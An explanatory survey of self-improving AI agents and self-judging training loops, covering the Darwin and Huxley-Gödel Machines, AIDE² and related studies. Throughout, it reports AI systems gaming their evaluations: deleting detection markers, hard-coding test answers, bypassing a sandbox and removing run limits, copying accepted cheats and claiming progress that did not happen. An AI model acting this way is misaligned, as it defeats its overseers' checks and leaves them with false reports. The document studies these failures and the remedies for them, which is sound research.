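Perhaps A looks worse in the pooled column because it is a good coder that is bad at improving itself, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret the mismatch. Or it may have been lucky on its 20 tests, in which case its children's results show how good it really was. Pooling helps either way, because it both adds tests and lengthens the horizon, but the correlations don't show how much of the benefit comes from each.

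### Results against earlier methods

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same starting agent and a budget of 800 test runs.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

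The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead in accuracy is small. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 34 tasks instead of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It saves much more time, but only part of that saving can come from how it chooses parents. It also runs tests and modifications in parallel, and it tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

A longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified gave better evidence of real improvement. The best agent it produced solved 40.1% of the tasks in a related benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent.

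### Waiting for descendants

A newly created agent has no tests and no descendants, so its pooled score is 0/0, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) points out. The 1s in the beta distribution avoid this by giving each new agent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, but every new agent then starts at 50%, regardless of what changed in its code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* instead tries to predict an edit's value before running it.

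The first real results can also mislead. When tests run in parallel, the easy tasks finish first. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias from easy tasks finishing first had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

A parent can also get too much credit for its descendants. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that designed its own selection rules. On one task, it rated each candidate by its own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. This kept a parent with a score of 1.13× ranked ahead of a candidate with a score of 2.85× and produced the two worst results of the batch, so the agent cut the weight of children's success to 5%. A successful child may already have everything useful in its parent.

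A longer horizon need not cost more, because the pooled score reuses tests that the search runs anyway. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer language model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took about 16 hours and $30, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43 hours and $45.

### A longer view of the same benchmark

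Descendants inherit their ancestor's changes and are tested on the same kinds of tasks, so a change that helps only on the benchmark will also raise the pooled score. Ren and colleagues used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, to guide both searches, then tested the final agents on two other benchmarks. They also tested their own method, which never scores candidates on tasks. It generates seven separate changes to the same parent, compares the code and combines the compatible ones, checking only that the result runs properly. The figures are averages of three runs.

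| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Combining changes without task scores | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 28 points on the tasks that guided it and about one point on each of the other benchmarks. The method that didn't use task scores gained nearly as much on SWE-bench Pro and far more on the other benchmarks.

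*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in the other direction. In its rerun of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent's score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot but fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The paper's own system improved on both benchmarks. It chooses parents by the same pooled score as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so a longer horizon can't explain its better transfer. It differs in how it picks test tasks and in what it shows the proposer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine shows the proposer a single failure, while the new system often shows it one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

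## Coding agents that rewrite themselves and their tests

Searches such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine improve coding agents by letting them edit their own files. The tests that score the agents are also files, as are the logs that some tests read. An agent can therefore raise its score by changing the tests or logs, and this has happened repeatedly since language models became able to revise programs.

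### Early cases

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. An improver is itself a piece of code, so they could run it on itself. They scored each improver I by its average result on n tasks:

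score of I = (1/n) × sum over the tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here, s is the starting solution to a task, u is the function that scores solutions, and L is the language model, which never changes. One to three rounds of self-revision with GPT-4 raised the average score on new examples of a puzzle about finding a pattern in noisy data, but scores fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. An improver developed on the puzzle reached 75.1% on a set of logic problems, compared with 21.2% for the original improver.

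Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote the limits on running time and function calls into the improver's own instructions, but later versions of the improver removed them. One solution had a reported accuracy of over 1,000%, an obvious error. Some of the generated code also bypassed a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Two systems from the Tokyo company Sakana AI had similar problems. In 2024 its AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers about them, ran into a time limit and tried to extend it instead of making its experiments faster. In 2025 the company announced large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels, small programs for graphics processors. Outside users found some of the speed-ups were false, and Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code.

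### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round goes like this:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
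2. Analyse the parent's logs from the benchmark and write a description of one feature to add.
3. Have the parent add that feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the set of real software faults, the strongest agents take 200 tasks in all.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

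A child doesn't have to beat any other agent to enter the archive. Its score mainly affects how often it becomes a parent. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only children that outscored their parents would have rejected both.

Only the agent's own code changes. The language model, benchmarks, scoring, archive and rule for choosing parents stay fixed, as does the procedure that turns logs into feature descriptions.

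After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search had used only 50 Polyglot tasks, on which the best agent scored 38.0%, or 7.3 points higher. Choosing the best of many agents on so few tasks would produce an overestimate of about this size.

Most of the changes were sensible. Agents learned to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports good evidence that these changes were not benchmark tricks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. With a newer language model swapped in, the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Ren and colleagues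 later reran the method from a much stronger starting agent and found no such transfer, perhaps because that agent had fewer basic faults to fix.

### The agent that removed the markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind these agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's response as ordinary text, without using any tool, when its context grew very long. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the fake logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

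The team tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. They replaced the usual benchmark score with one that rewarded avoiding fake tool calls, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for producing no fakes and, if it produced none, a second point for using real tools in every call to the model.

To detect fake tool calls, the agent's code added markers to its record whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The team hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents edited themselves, and told them not to change the markers. But the agents could still edit the code that wrote the markers, because it was in their own files.

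The search ran for 150 rounds and produced two agents of interest.

- **Node 96** scored 1.67, for instance by earning 2, 2 and 1 on the three tasks. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's output if no tool had run.
- **Node 114** scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, so the detector could no longer find fakes, and the model went on producing them.

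The score therefore ranked the two agents in the wrong order, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy. The search would also have favoured node 114 as a parent. Node 96's fix may also have removed some text that the detector looked for, but it presumably addressed the original problem by keeping fake results out of the agent's context.

Node 114's edit looked like ordinary tidying. It replaced the markers with a neater record format, with the code comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the detector, and the loop would have rewarded the edit either way.

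*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that this kind of hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions, so hiding them seems to have helped. But the paper gives no rates, and node 114 appeared even though the functions were hidden. The instruction not to touch the markers also failed. Sakana AI caught the hack because the archive records every change along each line of descent. Node 114 had only two changes to review, but checking eighty changes to a large program would take much longer.

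The detector depended on data that the agent produced about itself. Hidden checking code, like EURISKO's protected level, is of limited use if the agent can still change the records that the code reads. The sandbox could have kept its own log of tool runs that edits to the agent would not have affected.

### Agents that edit the improvement process

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that decides what to work on next. In *Hyperagents*, which extends the design, each agent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that edits the program, including its own code. The language model, the tasks and the evaluation stay fixed. The method for choosing parent agents is also fixed in the main experiments, but a preliminary experiment made it editable.

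This version worked on tasks outside coding, on which the original mostly failed unless people adapted it by hand. The median test score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain because the first agent failed to answer in the required format. The score measures agreement with past decisions, so an agent could do well without being able to write a good review.

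A transfer experiment tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. The researchers used agents evolved on paper review and robotics to develop a grader for olympiad mathematics over 50 rounds, keeping the editing part fixed.

| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| The editing part only | 0.62 |
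| Both parts | 0.63 |

The loop had thus improved its own proposer. Some agents had also written themselves a score tracker and a memory for plans and lessons. One entry recorded that a recent version accepted 94% of papers and had become less accurate, and a later entry contained a plan to correct this. An agent could edit these records, but a false entry would only have led to worse proposals. It could not have raised the agent's official score, because the evaluation didn't use them.

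The agents could not access the test tasks, which were used only for the final evaluation. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that withholding these tasks does not stop agents from gaming the training score.

### How often better scores bring no real gain

Node 114 was one agent in one run, so it can't show how common hacking is. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, which develops research agents, measured this. The study's agents rewrote code for a task rather than their own code, but they used the same cycle of editing, scoring and keeping what scored well.

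On KernelBench, the agents tried to speed up 43 kernels. They could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, while the researchers privately measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel installed. On ALE-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw their results on a few test cases, while the researchers scored them on the full set. The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the private one did not.

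By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were hacking. On KernelBench, the figure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. (The paper describes these last two figures both as hacking rates and as gaps between visible and real success.)

Some of these optimisations were clear exploits. A kernel that switches off gradients, for example, runs faster when tested alone but is useless for training. Others may have been harmless. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and noise could easily hide that. Noise can also make a worthless change count as hacking, because the best of 100 attempts will often look like an improvement by luck alone. The 73.8% includes any such cases, so the share of optimisations that involved deliberate cheating could be much lower.

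The study also tested whether agents could police themselves. At certain points, the agent reviewed its recent changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought it was, its later instructions included a warning.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
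| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Chance may partly explain why reviewing 15% of steps helped when reviewing 10% or 20% did not, since there is no obvious reason for the difference. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every apparent improvement was followed by much more hacking. The search still kept whatever had the best visible score, regardless of what the agent concluded in its reviews.

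### Passing the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent sees a full specification and a set of tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. The measure is

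gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often did much worse on the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of command, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

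The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent first wrote a real compiler. Later in the same search, it used an existing compiler to work out the right output for each visible test, stored the answers in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that only looked them up.

| Program | Length | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
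|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of answers | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden test scores as a sign of reward hacking, but an agent that honestly builds an incomplete program will also have a gap if the hidden tests are harder. They found a gap even in a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under continuous human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a large standard set of tests, all of which used valid programs.

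Adding more visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap either.

### How accepted cheats spread

A loop with an archive can also show the model proposing changes earlier successes, including any cheats that went undetected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond to such examples in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report a task that could not be done as specified.

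When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated if they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents both take the record as permission to cheat and learn a working method from it, and that they can learn the method even from a rejected cheat. He proposes accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

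Warnings reduced cheating if they came early enough. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty. Only 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty cheated on the second problem. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation itself.

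These agents did not rewrite themselves, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most experiments also used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect in a self-improvement loop would therefore depend heavily on the model and on whether the proposer can read other agents' code.

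### Private grades in AIDE²

The most encouraging result comes from the same company as the two studies of hacking rates. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², which rewrites an agent that improves code for machine learning and related problems. The agent works on each task with a public score to guide it and a fixed budget in dollars, then hands in one solution. AIDE² grades that solution on private data:

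grade of an agent = average private score of the solutions it hands in

A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it scores higher. The fixed budget prevents an agent from winning just by spending more. The final agent used much shorter prompts than the original, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

The grades were hidden only from the agent being tested. A separate agent wrote the rewrites, and it could see all earlier grades and the results behind them. The private tasks could therefore influence later rewrites, which the error guarantees for reused benchmarks don't allow. The final agent included a patch for a flaw in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single one failed. The patch made the score more accurate, but it also shows that a rewrite could affect the private evaluation.

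In the main eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites and raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four. These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, because Chen, Zhu and Zheng's formula predicts about four acceptances by chance in 99 proposals even when nothing improves. The results on four outside benchmarks are more convincing. On all four, the final agent beat the original and matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. On a weather-forecasting task, it scored 0.793, compared with 0.262 for the original and 0.404 for the engineers' agent.

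Srikanth and colleagues then checked for reward hacking on kernels, which had played no part in the selection. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model to train with it. They counted a combination as hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster by itself but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speed-up. The hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final one. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39%.

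### Why the findings differ

The results for AIDE² don't contradict the earlier studies, because it uses private grades to choose between agents, not between solutions. Within each task, the agent still follows a public score and can exploit it, as the final agent did in about a third of the kernel tests. But an agent that often hands in solutions that only look good will get a low private grade and be replaced. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A loop that used the public score would have accepted them, although noise may account for some of the disagreement between the two scores.

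More specifically, the hacking rate may have fallen because the final agent included a reminder in every request for code that private data would decide the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Vaid found that a sentence about how the system accepts work could greatly increase cheating, so a reminder like this one may well reduce it. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which of the rewrites lowered the hacking rate.

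The kernel tests for AIDE² gave agents 20 steps, while the workshop study ran for 100 and found that the problem grew with time. The two also define hacking differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Under the AIDE² definition, an agent that finds fewer speed-ups will have a lower hacking rate, because a kernel that isn't faster by itself can't count as hacking.

The drop from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 of the 38 combinations to 12. If the combinations were independent, that would be about twice the standard error, but some of them may share a kernel. All the hacking rates come from agents in the main run. That run shows that a loop can raise its score while hacking becomes less common, but other runs of the same loop might not repeat this. To find out how much the private grades contributed, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment several times from the same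 starting agent, with public scores deciding which rewrites to keep in half of the runs.

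## Systems that act as their own judge

AIDE² could grade its agents on private data because every task came with an objective score. Essays, research papers and unsolved problems have no such score, and human grading is slow and expensive, so many loops have the model grade its own answers. The model can then score well by producing work it rates highly, without having to find a weak point in the evaluator as a coding agent that alters its tests does.

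### Training a model on its own grades

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own judgments. The model answered instructions and graded its answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it on pairs of these answers, making the higher-graded one more likely and the other less likely. The updated model answered and graded the next batch.

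After three rounds, the model scored higher than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. It also became better at grading. However, the leaderboard uses a language model to compare answers, so part of the gain in score may have come from learning to write answers that such models rate highly.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory of self-rewarding training that uses a simplified reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives an answer. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely. For example, if a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each round squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 100%, the leading answer rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two. This helps if the leading answer is usually right, but if it is wrong, the model becomes more confident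 in a mistake.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

When a problem has a single final answer, the model can judge by voting. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this procedure:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label for that problem.
3. Each solution y receives a reward r(y), which is 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
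4. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The size and direction of the push in step 4 depend on the advantage:

advantage of y = r(y) − average reward for that problem

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but 20 of the 32 solutions say 12.

| Final answer | Solutions | Advantage with majority label | Advantage with true label |
|---|---|---|---|
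| 12 (wrong) | 20 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 15 (right) | 8 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| Other answers | 4 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

By itself, this update makes the wrong answer more common and the right one rarer. If 26 of the 32 solutions give 12 the next time, the average reward rises from 0.63 to 0.81. Once all 32 give 12, every solution earns the full reward, every advantage is zero, and the model stops learning from the problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a single problem in this way drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

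### How the training collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, was harder and contained 17,398 problems. Test accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600, reaching about three quarters of what training on true answers achieved, and then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

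*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a stranger case, in which the reasoning stayed sensible. At step 846 of training on science questions, another small model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0, and both solutions earned the full reward.

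The timing of the collapse depends on the data. Shafayat and colleagues also saw the collapse on MATH, an easier set, after more than two passes through the problems. They suspect that it comes sooner on hard problems because producing answers that agree is much easier than solving them. With only 30 problems, accuracy levelled off without collapsing, because the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem and further training then barely changed it.

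*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that small datasets prevent collapse, and that the step at which a model collapses predicts how much the model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models training as a race between the leading answers to a problem, in which one locks in early.

### Why many wrong votes do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that voting often corrects a wrong favourite answer, so it must do more than strengthen the favourite answer to each problem. Among test problems on which the majority was wrong, the majority became right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would explain.

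They attribute this to the way each update combines many problems and changes the same weights for all of them. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems. They estimate that the combined update still raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of these.

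The damage therefore depends on whether the errors push the weights in a common direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so if a batch becomes 16 times larger, their sum grows only about fourfold, while the useful signal shared across problems grows nearly sixteenfold. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting rewards that were originally correct. Randomly flipping up to 30% of them left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. The rule penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

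This suggests why the collapse is so severe. A model that answers 0 to every question makes the same error each time, so nothing cancels it out. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when errors are shared, or when repeated training on the same problems lets errors accumulate. Even in their own runs, which didn't collapse, training on true answers gave better final results.

### Keeping the votes useful

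Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. The first was to keep true answers for 1% of the problems and stop training when accuracy on those problems peaked. This worked well, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set.

The second was to compute the majority answers once, with the original model, and use them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. The labels can still be wrong, but the model can no longer raise its reward by changing them.

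The third approach was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented collapse through three passes and matched the results of training on true answers for the full set. It also worked when the easy problems were chosen by how strongly the original model's answers agreed with one another, which requires no true answers.

Another approach, *Co-rewarding* (2025), makes agreement harder to fake by drawing its reward from both the original and a rephrased version of each question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply on all three models tested.

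### Judges without an answer key

Votes work only when two answers can match exactly. For most other work, a model judges whether an answer is good. Such judges tend to favour their own writing. Park and Choi cite a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models can recognise their own text, and that the models better at recognising it also prefer it more strongly. They also cite Jane Pan and colleagues, who had language models repeatedly revise essays in response to a model's grades. The grades rose while the actual quality stagnated or declined.

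*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a task with definite answers, so the judge's mistakes could be measured. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou also measured accuracy by checking the model's answers against the true ones, but did not use this check in training.

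After two rounds, the model approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%. Only 20% were correct, about the same as before. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate hardly moved and accuracy rose by three points. The training method was the same in both runs, so the inflation came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward.

The wrong answers were shorter on average, no more elaborate than before, and neatly written, but they contained arithmetic errors. They also convinced other judges that had played no part in the training.

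| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Using several judges as the reward was no better. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the larger Qwen model, which was not part of that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

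### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to recompute each answer and reject it if unsure, but the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, this fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate's answer throughout. A Llama judge improved in the same way.

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

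share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems with reasoning, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. An acceptance rate of 72% means the candidate's answer was influencing the judge's supposedly independent calculation. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer must solve the task to grade it. If so, a judge that solves 70% of four-option questions and spreads its errors evenly would accept 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Zhou's judge performed far below its ability until it had to commit to an answer.

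Zhou then based the training reward on a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed flat. This remedy needs a capable judge. On programming tasks, writing a solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that can be compared for an exact match, which rules out essays and research papers.

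The gap between approval and accuracy was so large partly because of how Zhou weakened the model. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only about nine points when the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy. The inflation also doesn't always occur. With a Gemma model, it appeared in three of five runs.

### An agent that always reported progress

Even a capable judge can fail if nothing it reads contains the evidence of success. Park and Choi's agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more simulated users. It claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% brought none. The simulator ran on a separate network, and the researchers verified before each run that the agent couldn't reach it.

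They compared three acceptance rules, running each one three times for six cycles. The site began with about 33 sign-ups.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Changes kept, out of 6 | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 6.0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the pages and edits | 3.0 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 2.7 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

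One run that relied on the agent's own verdict shows how the losses came about. The first three changes removed unnecessary steps and made the page clearer, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The next three added customer praise and an email box, which are standard ways to improve such a page, but sign-ups fell to 91.

The stronger judge was instructed to demand evidence and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted did harm, and two it rejected would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could measure the page's length but had no information about how these particular users would react.

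The judge never wrongly accepted a change on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, such as having exactly three steps. The agent's own verdict was still useless because it accepted every change, including the half that achieved nothing.

Park and Choi also ran the version with measured sign-ups but told the agent only whether each change had passed, not the numbers. That run ended with 110 sign-ups instead of 113, which suggests that the acceptance rule mattered more than the detailed feedback.

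Park and Choi wrote the simulator's rules themselves, so the percentages from this small pilot could be very different elsewhere. The simulator was also only a proxy for a real website. It counted removing email verification as an improvement, while the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users. On a real website, the judge might have been right. Park and Choi ran the experiment because a real web service's agent had approved all 57 of its evaluated cycles over six weeks while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat.

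### Evolving the problems and the solutions together

A fixed judge becomes less useful once the system has learned to satisfy it. Coevolution lets the judge improve too. In 1990 the computer scientist Daniel Hillis used coevolution to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. He evolved one population of networks for sorting 16 numbers and another of small sets of test cases. A network scored well if it sorted the tests it was given, and a test set scored well if it exposed the networks' mistakes.

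Hillis's best network needed 65 comparisons without evolving tests and 61 with them, one more than the best design then known. The tests evolved towards whatever the current networks got wrong, so a network couldn't succeed by handling only a few easy cases. Hillis could also check the result conclusively, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 possible lists of sixteen 0s and 1s will sort any 16 numbers.

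Cycling is one of two well-known ways coevolution can go wrong. The networks adapt to the current tests and lose the ability to pass older ones. The tests then return to those older cases, and both populations keep changing without getting better. This resembles EURISKO's fleets A, B and C, each of which beat the next. Keeping some earlier opponents in the contest makes cycling less likely.

Selection can also fail when one side always beats the other. If every test defeats every network, all the networks score zero, and selection can't favor a nearly correct one over a hopeless one. The same happens to the tests if every network passes them all. The scores alone may not reveal either problem, because each population is measured only against the other.

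### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judge

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, coevolve agents and evaluators but check the evaluators against something outside the loop. (The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.) Each version of the system contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge some of the work, and an agent that edits all of this code. The search picks versions to modify by their descendants' results, like the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It runs in periods called epochs:

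1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and grades every agent of the relevant kind.
2. Meanwhile, the search also develops new evaluators and tests them on a ground-truth anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if its estimated score on the anchor is higher. In a tie, the incumbent stays.
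4. After a replacement, the search erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator. It regrades old agents only when it returns to them.

If outdated scores weren't erased, a paper-writing agent that had collected high marks from a lenient reviewer could stay ahead of a better agent graded only by a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues turned off erasure, outdated scores piled up and the replacements eventually stopped. To limit regrading, they schedule possible replacements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, which keeps the total regrading to at most twice the evaluation budget.

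Step 3 deliberately uses a low estimate of each evaluator's true score, the 5th percentile of its plausible range. An evaluator that gets 9 of 10 examples right receives an estimate of about 64%, while one that gets 80 of 100 right receives about 73%, so a few lucky results aren't enough for an evaluator to win.

Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of it. Then

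Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

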